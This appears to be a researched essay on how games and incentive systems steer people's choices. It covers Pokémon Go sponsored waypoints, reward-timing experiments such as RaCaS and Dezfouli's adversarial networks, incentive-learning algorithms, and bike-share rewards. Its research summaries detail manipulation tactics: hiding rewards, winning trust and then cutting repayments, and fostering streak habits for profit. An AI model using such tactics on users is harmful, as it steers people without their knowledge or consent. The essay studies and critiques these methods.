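The sample probably leans toward satisfied sponsors. Niantic funded the research and supplied the list of businesses, of which 166 received invitations and 36 completed an interview. One business dropped out because so few players used its waypoint that it saw no point in being interviewed. In 32 of the 35 businesses, the participant had played the game before joining, and some had joined mainly for their own enjoyment. Niantic had also suspended payments at the time, so the businesses were judging a service they were getting for free. Even so, only nine thought the normal price was worth paying,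 while 16 thought it was too high.

The interviews better explain why owners found it hard to judge the effect on sales. Niantic's statistics covered activity in the game and were not linked to sales records. Pandemic settings let players use a waypoint from further away, so some may never have reached the shop. One owner said that local players had learned not to bother the businesses attached to gyms, and another assumed that people who drove up for raids moved on to the next one. A restaurant used the statistics to schedule its promotion on Wednesdays, when the most players were around. Dunham and colleagues point out that the game already had a weekly raid hour on Wednesdays, so those players may have been nearby even without the promotion.

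One business advertised a free collectible pin in its waypoint's description, and between seven and 12 people came in to claim one in the first week. These visitors had evidently read the description, though some could have been regular customers.

Anecdotes from 2016 are more dramatic but less reliable. The best known is about L'inizio Pizza Bar in New York, whose manager spent about $10 on lures. MacRumors (2016), citing Bloomberg, reported that food and drink sales rose about 30% compared with a typical weekend. eWeek, citing the New York Post, reported a rise of about 75%. Either increase could be real, but one weekend at one restaurant during the game's first days is weak evidence of how a waypoint normally affects sales.

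Shops that happened to have a PokéStop also tended to advertise. Inverse describes a restaurant in Austin, Texas, that held a lure party, promoted it on social media and sent staff out to invite players in. A busy day there would be due to the party as well as the game. According to Youngblood in *Case Study*, other owners saw no change or said the players were already customers.

Large sponsors have reported gains too. AR Insider (2021) reports an average revenue increase of 10.5% for 7-Eleven, which ran raids around thousands of its shops in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. It also reports that 58% of players had bought something at a business. These are promotional figures without a comparison group. A chain of that size could easily have produced better evidence by randomly choosing which shops got a raid and comparing their sales with those of the other shops.

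### Randomised offers and the shop next door

*Mobile Targeting Using Customer Trajectory Patterns* (Ghose, Li and Liu, 2019) describes an experiment of this kind, with discounts sent to people's phones in a large shopping mall over 14 days in June 2014. The researchers randomly assigned shoppers to receive no offer, a randomly chosen offer, an offer based on their current location, or an offer based on their path through the mall, and analysed 83,370 responses. People who got offers based on their paths were more likely to use them, used them sooner and spent more.

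The whole mall also earned more from these offers, which suggests that the shops were not just taking customers from one another. The effect was weaker at weekends and among shoppers who liked to browse. Ghose and colleagues suggest that a well-aimed offer can reduce impulse buying, since someone who goes straight to one shop passes fewer others. A reward can therefore increase spending at the targeted business while doing little for those nearby, or even harming them.

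Fong, Fang and Luo (2015), in *Geo-Conquesting*, tested offers aimed at a competitor's customers. They sent discounts of different sizes to people near a retailer, near its competitor and in a similar area near neither. Near the retailer, larger discounts brought diminishing returns, partly because they went to people who would have paid more. Near the competitor, returns grew with the size of the discount. This fits the choice model, in which people already heading elsewhere need a big reward to change their minds, but nearly all the resulting sales are ones the retailer would not otherwise have made.

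An added sale for the retailer may still be a lost sale for its competitor. Only one of them made offers in this experiment. If both had, they might have swapped some customers and ended up with the same number as before, after giving discounts to all of them.

A coupon is worth something only to a person who buys, while a PokéStop in Pokémon Go rewards anyone who comes close enough. The experiments show that offers on a phone can change where people shop, but the size of the effect may not carry over to a game.

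The Houston result doesn't show whether diners spent more in total or just ate somewhere else. Suppose every extra customer at the 327 restaurants near a waypoint had come from one of the roughly 3,100 without one. Each of those would have lost, on average, only about a tenth of what each of the 327 gained, so the study would have found almost the same difference between the groups as if all the spending had been new. To separate added spending from displaced spending, a researcher would have to look specifically at nearby competitors and at total spending in the area. Some spending may also move in time, such as when a customer who would have come on Friday comes on Thursday for a raid.

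### Zuboff's charge that the game herds its players

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, objects that Pokémon Go herded people toward businesses that had paid for their presence. She compares the fee per visit with the fee per click that made Google rich, and notes that Niantic began inside Google. In her account, while the players believed they were the ones playing, the company and its sponsors played a second game in which the players' movements were the product. She sees Pokémon Go as a trial run for technology that changes people's behaviour without their awareness, for someone else's profit.

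She is right about the incentive. When a chain pays per visit, Niantic earns the same amount for getting people to the chain's stores whether or not they wanted to go.

One reply is that shops have always done this. In 2016, before Zuboff's book came out, Kill Screen compared the McDonald's deal to attracting families with treats for children or film tie-ins. Players get something they want, can see the sponsor's name and are free to ignore it. Some players in the interviews finished a raid and drove off without buying anything, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they were being herded.

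The comparison with a free toy is only partly convincing. A restaurant that gives away toys controls only its own offer, while the company behind Pokémon Go controls the map on which all the offers appear, including the unpaid ones. It could make the alternatives less attractive without telling anyone. Neither the Houston study nor the interviews contain evidence that it has done so, but a player would find it hard to notice if it had.

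Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), makes a different objection to Zuboff's wider argument. He thinks she puts too much trust in what technology companies tell advertisers about their power to influence people. Niantic made claims of this kind when it told potential sponsors that 73% of players changed their walking route every week because of its game and that 84% had visited a business while playing. These figures don't prove herding, because Niantic published them to sell waypoints and players may have visited the businesses for reasons other than the game.

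The independent evidence suggests a weaker effect than Niantic's sales material or Zuboff's language implies. A 5.7% rise in reviews could mean that a few players changed where they ate and most carried on as usual. But neither the Houston study nor the interviews measured added visits to paid waypoints, so the effect could be much larger at some sponsors. A small effect would not fully answer Zuboff's objection, which is that people are moved for a purpose they don't know about. That could be wrong even if it happened to only a few people. Whether her objection applies depends partly on what players are told. GameStop's gyms carried its name, for example, though that may not be enough for consent.

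## How the timing of rewards alone can bias a choice

A sponsor's name on a gym tells players who paid for it, but not how the game company decides when rewards will appear there. That timing can change people's choices even if the total reward stays the same. The best evidence comes from simple computer games in which researchers can fix the total and vary only the timing.

### One hundred choices and fifty rewards

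*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced an academic contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. Each participant chooses between two options 100 times. After each choice, she learns whether it earned her a one-cent reward, but not whether the other option would have. Her goal is to collect as many rewards as she can.

The contestants are researchers, and each designs a reward schedule to get her to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. Before every choice, the schedule can place a reward behind the target, the other option, both or neither, but over the whole session it must place exactly 25 behind each. This rule prevents designers from putting every reward behind the target, so they control only the timing.

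The competition had two tracks, static and dynamic. A static schedule gives every participant the same fixed sequence of rewards, and there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules. A dynamic schedule is a program that places each reward based on the participant's choices so far.

Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two ways of designing a schedule. Choice architecture relies on general psychological principles, such as that first impressions often carry extra weight. An architect might therefore put the target's 25 rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. Choice engineering uses a mathematical model to predict how likely a person is to pick each option, given what has happened to her so far. The engineer searches for the schedule that produces the most target choices in the model.

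They illustrated the difference with simulated participants who followed a standard model called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each option is and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. The architect's schedule led these simulated participants to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule engineered for Q-learners reached 64%, and a dynamic one reached 70%. But a static schedule engineered for a different model of choice reached only 53%, less than the architect's rule of thumb. Engineering therefore works only if the model is accurate, and the competition would test which models described real people accurately enough.

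### The arithmetic of hidden rewards

A participant finds a reward only if she picks the option it is behind. The number she can expect to find on each side is therefore

found on target = 25 × (average chance that she picks the target when it holds a reward)

found on other = 25 × (average chance that she picks the other option when it holds a reward)

Suppose a designer places 25 rewards on each option. The target's rewards come at moments when the player picks the target 80% of the time, and the other option's rewards come at moments when she picks that option only 25% of the time. The player will find about 25 × 0.80 = 20 rewards on the target and 25 × 0.25 ≈ 6 on the other option. The remaining 19 or so still count toward the other option's total of 25, but she never learns they were there.

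If she picks the target 70 times, she gets a reward on 20 of those picks, or 29%. She picks the other option 30 times and gets a reward on about 6 of those, or 21%. If the designer had placed the rewards at random, both options would have given one 25% of the time. Her preference for the target is a reasonable response to what she has seen. It also makes the other option's later rewards easier to hide, because she picks that option less often.

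A static schedule can hide rewards only at times when people in general are unlikely to look, while a dynamic schedule can use the habits of the individual player. In a location-based game, a designer could make 25 rare creatures appear in each of two squares over a month. The creatures in one square could appear at lunchtime, when a certain player walks through it, and those in the other could appear while she is at work.

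### RaCaS and the appeal of a pattern

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick, the algorithm that produced the strongest preference in the competition. The team's own account, *Behind RaCaS*, traces the idea to informal tests of their static schedules, in which colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic. The team guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will keep following it even if it brings no extra reward.

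RaCaS begins by rewarding every second click on the target. From the 12th choice it rewards every third click, from the 26th every fourth, and from the 41st every fifth. It then shortens the gaps, rewarding every fourth click from the 61st choice and every third from the 81st. A participant who keeps choosing the target can work out each pattern and then notice it change. If she tries the other option, the pattern stops, and it starts again only once she has returned to the target for a while. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the algorithm goes back to an easier pattern so that she doesn't give up.

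The algorithm still has to place 25 rewards behind the other option. It puts many of them there when the target's next reward is due. Someone who thinks she has found the pattern will want to check it, so she is unlikely to switch then. The algorithm puts any leftover rewards at the end of the session.

The organisers tested all the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon's task marketplace, Mechanical Turk. The 262 who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. The team had entered two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%, both about five percentage points ahead of the best static schedule.

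The standardised effect size (Cohen's d), which is the average shift away from an even split divided by the spread among participants, was 1.16. This implies a spread of about 17 percentage points. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their result with a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at only 0.04 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. The comparison overstates the advantage of RaCaS, because many of those nudges had to overcome people's habits and real preferences, whereas participants in the RaCaS study had no prior reason to care which of the two options they chose. RaCaS also changed how many rewards people found on each side, which a nudge in the strict sense would not do.

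About three-quarters of the rewards participants found were on the target side (roughly 19 out of 25), which is close to the 20 and 6 in the example above.

Participants who favoured either side more strongly tended to earn fewer rewards (correlation −0.35). Those who picked the target between 40% and 60% of the time earned 28 rewards on average, while everyone else averaged 24.6. One reason is that the leftover rewards came at the end, where only people who were still trying both options could find them. The organisers did not assign people to be more or less biased, so the less biased participants may also have earned more because they paid closer attention. As a group, RaCaS participants earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random, and less than those who faced the other algorithms.

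The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the pattern itself. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that people may have liked being able to predict the rewards, feeling in control, or avoiding risk. RaCaS also combined the pattern with hiding the other option's rewards, and hiding them makes the target more rewarding per click whether or not anyone notices a pattern. A version that hid those rewards just as well but delivered the target's rewards irregularly would help separate the two effects.

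### Two lessons from one competition

The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. But the RaCaS team, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, had come first with a qualitative idea about human nature, and they took this as a sign that models based solely on learning from rewards may be incomplete.

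Much of the disagreement probably arises because the competition had two tracks. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule was based on CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies in how people choose, including following recent trends, repeating the last choice and exploring. Since RaCaS beat every other entry in both tracks, the CATIE schedule can have come first only among the static schedules. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also note that the organisers' 2023 preprint on the competition was about the static track.

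The RaCaS team had also entered static schedules based on intuition. These grouped the target's rewards early and placed the other option's rewards just after a target reward, when the team expected few people to switch. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the best of these schedules produced a preference of about 64% for the target, not significantly different from the winner's result. Hebrew University says that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition alone. Both statements could be true if CATIE significantly outperformed the intuitive schedules as a group but not the best one.

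RaCaS could react to each participant's choices, so its lead over the static CATIE schedule doesn't show that intuition beats modelling either. Dan and Loewenstein pointed out in 2019 that a dynamic schedule built on an accurate model can't do worse than a static one, since the program can always follow a fixed sequence regardless of the participant's choices. A fair test would compare an intuitive dynamic schedule with one built from a good model of human choice. No single experiment has made that comparison directly, but a separate team had built a model-based dynamic schedule for the same task five years earlier.

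### A program that learned where to put the rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program, which they call the adversary, to design the reward schedule instead of writing its rules by hand.

The researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from 484 people who had played the same 100-choice game without an adversary. The network kept a small memory, which it updated after each choice with the option the person had picked and whether that choice was rewarded. From this memory it calculated the probability that the person would pick each option next. The training penalty for each prediction was −log(π), where π is the probability the network had given to the option the person then picked. The penalty is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%, so the network improved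 most by correcting its confident mistakes.

They then froze this network and used it as a simulated person to train a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. Before each choice, the adversary received the first network's memory and predicted probabilities, the number of the current choice, and the number of rewards already used on each option. It then decided whether to place a reward behind the target, the other option, both or neither, and scored a point whenever the simulated person picked the target. The game's software enforced the limit of 25 rewards per option. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with real people.

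Finally, they tried the adversary on 157 new participants from Mechanical Turk. The first network tracked each person's choices so that the adversary could respond to them. Participants picked the target 70% of the time on average, a little less than the simulated person's 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the participants may have differed from the people whose choices trained the network.

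In its games against the simulated person, the adversary often started with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person was choosing the target steadily, the adversary used up the other option's rewards, which went unnoticed, and rewarded the target only occasionally, saving rewards for later. If the simulated person strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In one game, the simulated person tended to try the other option once and then go straight back to the target. The adversary began placing a reward on the other option just after each of these visits.

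These tactics worked less well on players unlike those the adversary had trained on. Each adversary produced a preference of more than 73% in the kind of player it had trained on, but the one trained on human choices produced only 55.2% in Q-learners, and the one trained on Q-learners produced 58.1% in the simulated human. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, schedules engineered for the wrong model also did poorly.

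The adversary's 70% nearly matched RaCaS's score, though the two were never tested against each other and were played by different groups of workers. This result is the best evidence so far that a model-based dynamic schedule can match an intuitive one. It also suggests that a designer doesn't need to plan a pattern for people to discover, because Dezfouli and colleagues specified only which choices would score, and the adversary learned how to hide rewards.

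### Mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other games. In one, a go/no-go task, participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary was trained to cause as many errors as possible by changing when the rare shapes appeared, but not how many there were. During training, a network that had learned from 770 other people stood in for the participants. The adversary received no information about each participant's responses, so its method was closer to a static schedule. It spread the rare shapes through the session but put more of them toward the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. This experiment varied the timing of shapes, not rewards, but it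 shows that timing can change behaviour even if the designer never reacts to the individual.

The other game tested trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could invest some with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner, here the adversary, decided how much to send back. The team used data from 232 people whose partner had repaid at random to train two adversaries, then tested both. One, trained to earn as much as possible, played 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. It repaid generously early on to win people's trust, then cut repayments sharply and sent back nothing in the last round.

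The other adversary played 155 people and aimed to make both sides' earnings equal. If someone invested 10 units, which became 30, the adversary returned about a third, so that each side ended the round with 20. The gap in earnings was smaller than with a random partner. The same training method can therefore serve a goal that most participants would probably accept, so whether a schedule counts as manipulation depends on more than the technique behind it. The trust game is weaker evidence about timing, though, because the adversary could also choose how much to give back in total.

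### When an early advantage fades

Two recent experiments suggest that putting the best rewards first often isn't enough to steer people's choices.

Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, asked students to choose between doors that always paid the same number of points and risky doors that paid either more or less. In one experiment, a risky door gave one group its better outcome 80% of the time in the first block of trials, 50% in the second and 20% in the third. Another group got the same odds in reverse order. Another experiment varied the odds of the most extreme outcomes in the same way. Everyone then had 50% odds for the last three blocks. Across both experiments, with 382 participants in total, the order made no lasting difference to how often people chose the risky doors.

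The design probably helped people correct their first impressions. In half of the trials, only one door was available and participants had to open it, so they kept learning about every door whether or not they liked it. RaCaS and Dezfouli's adversary, by contrast, worked by keeping people from learning much about the option they avoided. A third experiment, with 390 participants, changed the range of prizes instead of the odds, and there early experience did have a lasting effect. Adding a door with unusually high and low prizes affected people's choices if it came early in the session, but not if it came later.

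Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, let people choose freely and hid nothing from them. Participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, the experimenters showed them 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other, with the same share of winning balls in each. Seeing more wins from one bag can lead people to think it is better. The uneven draws did not produce a lasting bias in the later choices of people drawing for rewards, but there were signs of one in people trying to avoid something unpleasant, who also misjudged the odds when asked. A daily streak may be more like avoiding something unpleasant than drawing for rewards, because a player loses it by missing a day, but the study did not test streaks.

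People also differ in how easily a schedule can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed how adversaries change people's behaviour in the two-option and go/no-go games, and classed 36% of participants as resistant. People's behaviour before the adversary started partly predicted who would be susceptible. An average preference of 70% may therefore combine a large effect on some people with almost none on others, and a designer who could identify the susceptible people could concentrate on them.

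### From a screen to a street

The experiments measured clicks, which are weak evidence of where people would walk. Each reward was worth one cent, and the least biased RaCaS participants earned 3.4 cents more than the rest, so participants had little reason to think hard about where to click. All the participants in the competition and in Dezfouli's experiments were online workers who played for only minutes. A player who chose between two parks once a day would need more than three months to make 100 choices, and by then she might have moved house or lost interest in the game.

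Participants also chose between two equally close options, neither of which had other attractions such as a pond or a friend to meet, and they could not choose to stay at home. In the logit model described earlier, a push that raises the chance of choosing an option from 50% to 70% would add little to the chance of choosing a place people almost never go. This assumes the push would be just as strong outdoors, which none of these experiments tested.

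Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that RaCaS might be less effective in the real world, but they argue that 69.8% could be a lower bound on what it can do, because they chose some of its settings arbitrarily and better ones may exist. That is plausible for the same game on the same screen, but better settings wouldn't make up for the distances and rival attractions that the game leaves out. Dezfouli called his team's research "theoretical" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked, although he thought its implications could be "quite staggering".

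Hiding rewards would also be harder in a game with a map. Participants in the experiments never found out what they had missed, whereas a Pokémon Go player can see nearby waypoints and creatures before she decides where to walk. Friends can tell her about the rest, and most of the players interviewed in 2016 never played alone. The map helps less with a creature that appears across town while she is at work and disappears before she checks her phone.

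## How AI systems learn to set incentives for people

The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained had a fixed number of rewards to hide. A system that pays people to go somewhere can usually choose how much to offer, but larger offers cost more, and the amount a given person needs is unknown in advance. Researchers have worked out how a program can learn this amount from people's responses, and bike-share operators have tried such payments in practice.

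### Paying people whose preferences are unknown

Suppose a system meets people one at a time. In round t it chooses a set of incentives, written x_t, with an amount for each place the person could go. She adds these amounts to whatever she already thinks of the places, then picks one. The system sees only her choice. If she goes to place a, the system's payoff for that round is

payoff = v(a) − x_t(a)

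where v(a) is what a visit to that place is worth to the operator, and x_t(a) is the incentive the operator has to pay for it. The system tries to make its total payoff over all the rounds as large as possible.

In a made-up example, a visit to a quiet square is worth $2 to the operator. With no reward, 10% of people go there. An offer of $0.50 attracts 20%, $1 attracts 50%, and $1.50 attracts 60%. The operator's average payoff per person, after rewards, is $0.20, $0.30, $0.50 and $0.30, so $1 is the best offer. But the system starts without these percentages, so it has to test offers, including bad ones that lose money or visits. If it stops testing too early, it may settle on $0.50 even though $1 works better.

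The payoff counts every visit, including those that would have happened without payment. The system can still learn not to pay for those visits, as long as it sometimes offers nothing. If 90% of people went to the square unpaid, offering nothing would earn $1.80 per person, while offering $1 could never earn more than $1 per person. A game company that charges sponsors per visit has no such reason to economise on rewards.

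### Learning from a stream of strangers

Liu, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals*, studied how well a system can do when different kinds of people arrive in an unpredictable order. One of their algorithms rewards a single place at a time. It assumes that a small change in the incentive changes people's choices only slightly, as in the logit model. In outline, it works like this:

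1. The system lists its possible offers, pairing each place with each of several evenly spaced amounts. Ten places and 11 amounts, from nothing to $1 in steps of 10 cents, make 110 offers.
2. It gives every offer the same chance of being drawn.
3. When someone arrives, it draws an offer at random and shows it to her.
4. It records where she goes and calculates the payoff.
5. It raises the chances of offers that have paid well and lowers the others, correcting for the fact that it has tried some offers more often than others.
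6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 with the next person.

The system learns which offers work on the crowd as a whole. People are never asked what they like, and the system doesn't require information about what kind of person each one is.

Liu and colleagues measure how much payoff the system loses while learning. This loss, called regret, is the difference between the system's total payoff and what the best single offer would have earned if used from the start. They prove that after T people, the regret is at most proportional to T^(2/3). The average regret per person therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so the system needs eight times as many people to halve it. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Learning at this rate would be slow for a café with a few hundred customers, but not for a game with ten million players a day.

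Learning can fail completely if people respond only at exact thresholds that the system doesn't know. In one of Liu's examples, 40% of people go to the most valuable place only if they get at least a certain amount. The other 60% also switch to it if they get any more than that, which makes the offer too expensive. Only the exact amount works well, and a system can keep narrowly missing it forever. Real crowds are probably easier to learn about, because people's thresholds vary, so a slightly wrong offer loses only a few of them.

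A system that deals with the same people repeatedly can also estimate each person's preferences. *Adaptive Incentive Design* (Ratliff and Fiez, 2018) describes a planner that has decided what everyone should do. In each round, the planner offers incentives, compares people's responses with its predictions and corrects its estimates of their preferences. It then calculates new incentives that would make the planned action each person's best choice if the estimates were right.

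Ratliff and Fiez prove that the estimates can approach the truth exponentially fast, but only under demanding conditions. The planner must already know the general form of people's preferences, and people's responses must vary enough for the planner to infer the rest. The same method works whether the planner seeks revenue or the public good.

People may not know their own preferences either. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, showed that a system can estimate what someone values while she is still learning this herself, using only the incentives it has offered and the choices she has made. The method, which they tested on simulated energy contracts, assumes that her wrong choices are rare enough and that she isn't trying to work out how the system sets its offers.

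### Paying riders to walk to another bike

In the morning, bike-share commuters empty the stations in residential areas and fill those near offices, so some riders can't find a bike and others can't find a free dock. Operators usually send trucks to move the bikes, but they can also pay riders to use a different station.

Singla, Santoni and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing Users for Balancing Bike Sharing Systems*, tested incentives for 30 days with the bike-share operator in Mainz, Germany. When a rider wanted a bike, an app read her location and could offer her money to walk to another station that had too many bikes. It offered nothing if her nearest station already had too many, since she would probably go there anyway. In simulations, this rule alone made the system more than 50% more efficient, which shows how much money an operator can waste paying for visits that riders would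 have made anyway.

The operator set the goal, and riders saw the suggested station and the payment before deciding. They accepted about 60% of the offers and were less likely to accept when the walk was longer. Most participants collected five payments or fewer, though a few collected more than 50. Singla and colleagues measured how riders responded but not whether fewer people found stations empty. The app assumed that everyone would otherwise use the nearest station, so some riders may have been paid to use one they already preferred.

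The team had designed an algorithm to learn the best payment, but the trial had too few participants for that, so it used a fixed payment based on a survey. The algorithm looks for the price p that moves the largest share of riders within a budget. That share is

min{F(p), B / (N × p)}

where F(p) is the share of riders who would accept the price, B is the budget and N is the number of riders. The second term is the share the operator can afford to pay. Suppose it has €100 for 200 riders. At €0.50 it could pay everyone, but only 30% accept. At €1, 55% would accept and it can afford 50%. At €2, 80% would accept but it can afford only 25%. The best of these prices is €1, which moves half the riders.

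F(p) is unknown at the start, so the algorithm adds a bonus to its estimate for any price it has rarely tried. It therefore keeps testing a price until there is good evidence that another is better. In a simulation based on bike rentals in Boston and the survey answers, the algorithm did almost as well as the best fixed price within a day. The trial in Mainz tested payments on real riders but did not test the learning.

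*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Rebalancing Dockless Bike Sharing Systems* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that controls payments across many areas of a bike-sharing scheme in which riders can leave bikes almost anywhere. The program receives the number of bikes in each area, recent demand, the share of riders who have gone without a bike, and the money left in its budget. It then sets a payment for each area and scores a point for every rider who gets a bike. Only riders who can't find a bike in their own area receive an offer, which names a payment and a bike in a neighbouring area.

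Pan and colleagues used Mobike's records of 102,361 bike-share trips in Shanghai. Their program came close to the results of a method that could look 24 time slots ahead, and it also worked in areas where it had not trained.

However, the riders who received these payments were simulated. Each accepted an offer if the payment covered the cost of walking. That cost rose with the square of the distance, so a walk twice as long required four times the money. The Shanghai records show where people rode, but not how they would have responded to a payment.

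The same caution applies to the newest results. *Incentive-based Fleet Rebalancing in Vehicle-Sharing Systems via Equilibrium-Constrained Optimal Control* (Tihanyi and Belgioioso, 2026) uses bike-share data from Helsinki to design fare discounts that steer riders to other pick-up points. The discounts cut the number of people who gave up on the service by up to 99% compared with offering no discounts, and cost up to 52% less than simpler rules. But the paper models riders' responses with logit formulas, in which a large enough discount will attract almost anyone, whereas about 20% of respondents to Singla's survey said they would not take part at any price.

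An operator may need to steer only a few people. In the bike-share simulations in *Combinatorial Bandits for Incentivizing Agents with Dynamic Preferences* (2018), less than 1% of users were matched with an incentive on average. The rest could benefit from better-stocked stations without seeing an offer. The steering would be hard to detect from averages across all users.

### Bike Angels in New York

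New York's Citi Bike has used rewards of this kind since 2016, when it began its Bike Angels programme after researchers at Cornell University suggested paying riders to help balance the system. Ride-hailing companies balance theirs by raising and lowering prices. *Analytics and Bikes*, the Cornell team's account, explains that Citi Bike's operator, Motivate, could not do the same because its agreements with cities required it to sell annual passes with unlimited rides, so the programme used points instead.

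A map marks some stations as places to take a bike and others as places to return one, while the rest are neutral. Riders earn points for taking a bike from a station with too many or bringing one to a station with too few. They earn double for a ride that does both.

At first, the labels for each rush hour were the same every weekday. Riders could plan around them, but some points went to rides that didn't help or made shortages worse. The team then began calculating the labels from current conditions. For each station, a statistical model estimates how many people will arrive over the coming hours and find no bike or no free dock. One more returned bike can change that number by at most one. If it would lower the number, riders earn points for returning bikes there.

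In the data from the first trial, updating the labels every 15 minutes was enough to reward exactly the right rides. Updating them hourly achieved more than 97.5% of the benefit. More frequent updates make the rewards harder to predict, because a station that offers points when a rider sets out may have stopped offering them by the time she arrives. Motivate chose to update the labels every 15 minutes. The model learns about demand at stations rather than the preferences of individual riders, so two people who make the same trip at the same time should earn the same points.

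Citi Bike riders are told who is paying them, what for and roughly how much, which is more than Pokémon Go players are told. Citi Bike's *Bike Angels Rewards Program* explains that members who sign up earn rewards for moving bikes to where people need them. They must also accept Lyft's *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (2024), since Lyft now runs Citi Bike. According to Citi Bike's *Rewards*, ten points buy $1.50 of credit for Lyft's services.

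The Cornell team, which helped design Bike Angels, estimates that the programme improved service in New York as much as the trucks did, and that achieving the same with vehicles would cost over $1 million a year. The team gives no comparison group. It scored the rewards by calculating how much each rewarded ride reduced expected shortages, so a commuter's ride from a full station to an empty one every morning counts as a success even if she would have made the trip without points. The programme's added effect could therefore be smaller than the team's figures suggest.

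The scheme was still running in April 2026, when Citi Bike (2026) listed it alongside trucks, vans and valets as a way to redistribute bikes. The company reported rebalancing 74,753 bikes that month, about one for every 53 trips. Rewards have not solved the problem everywhere. The New York City report *Comptroller's Review of Citi Bike Finds Worrying Decreases in Service Reliability* found that the number of bikes moved between stations fell by 80% from 2014 to 2022, leaving some areas short of bikes or docks. A model that minimises total shortages across the city can also leave persistent ones in a neighbourhood where few people ride.

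### When people learn the rules

Riders can learn how a system responds to them, too. FOX 5 NY's *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big* describes "station flipping", in which riders moved bikes between stations to create a shortage and then earned points for fixing it. Mark Epperson, an actor who moved bikes with 10 to 15 other riders, said he made between $1,000 and $2,000 a month over one summer. He said others made as much as $8,000. Lyft wrote to some riders asking them to stop, and Epperson said they did.

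David Shmoys, a Cornell professor who helped build the algorithm, said the riders had created shortages where there were none. Every rewarded trip may still have counted as useful in the model, because the station really was short of bikes by then. A count of successful rides would have risen without the service improving.

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, are more optimistic about schemes that tailor payments to each person. They use "manipulation" to mean a person misleading the system about her preferences. In their model, an authority infers someone's type from her past choices and offers the payment it has set for that type. A commuter who likes the train might pretend to prefer driving to get a larger subsidy for taking the train, but she would then have to drive on days when she would rather not. They prove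 that having to act against her preferences limits what she can gain, and that the limit is tighter when types are harder to tell apart. Simulations using London travel data support the result.

That protection doesn't apply to station flipping. Bike Angels pays according to the state of a station, which a few riders can change in a morning without pretending to be anyone else. In Araldo's model, people act alone and their choices don't affect the offers others receive.

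### When it pays to change the person

So far, the person's preferences have been fixed and the system has only had to discover them. But incentives can also change what people want, and some researchers design systems to do this for the person's benefit. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) considers someone who wants to recover from a shoulder injury but keeps skipping her exercises. An AI system can make the exercises feel less burdensome, perhaps with a badge or a payment, or help her give more weight to the future, perhaps by asking her to imagine it vividly. The system gains points if she reaches her goal, and loses points if she gives up and each time it intervenes.

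The best plan depends on the patient. In one example, a patient who cares little about the future and finds the exercises very unpleasant gets help only at the last step before her goal, because earlier help would be wasted. An equally short-sighted patient who finds them only mildly unpleasant gets help from the beginning, but none at the last step. In both cases the goal is the patient's own. Nofshin and colleagues assume that each intervention wears off at once. If the effects lasted, the system would have to account for the changes it was causing in her.

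A system can also change people without anyone intending it. Suppose a daily visit to a café is worth $2 to the operator, and a player will come for a reward of $1.50. Paying her that much every day earns the operator $0.50 a day, or $15 over 30 days. But suppose a reward of $2.50 a day for ten days would make her so attached to her streak that she then came every day without a reward. The operator would lose $5 in the first ten days and earn $40 in the next 20, or $35 in total. A program scored on the operator's profit over 30 days could learn to do this by trial and error, even though its designers had asked only for visits at a low cost.

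Which offer scores better depends on how many days count toward the score. Over ten days, the steady $1.50 would earn $5 and the streak would lose $5. The streak comes out ahead only from the 17th day. A program that scored each offer by the next visit alone would be unlikely to choose the streak, because of its early losses. Pan's program did count later results, with a small discount for each time slot. But it couldn't have learned to change its simulated riders, because their dislike of walking was fixed. The same program could find new strategies if it kept learning from real riders, whose habits can change.

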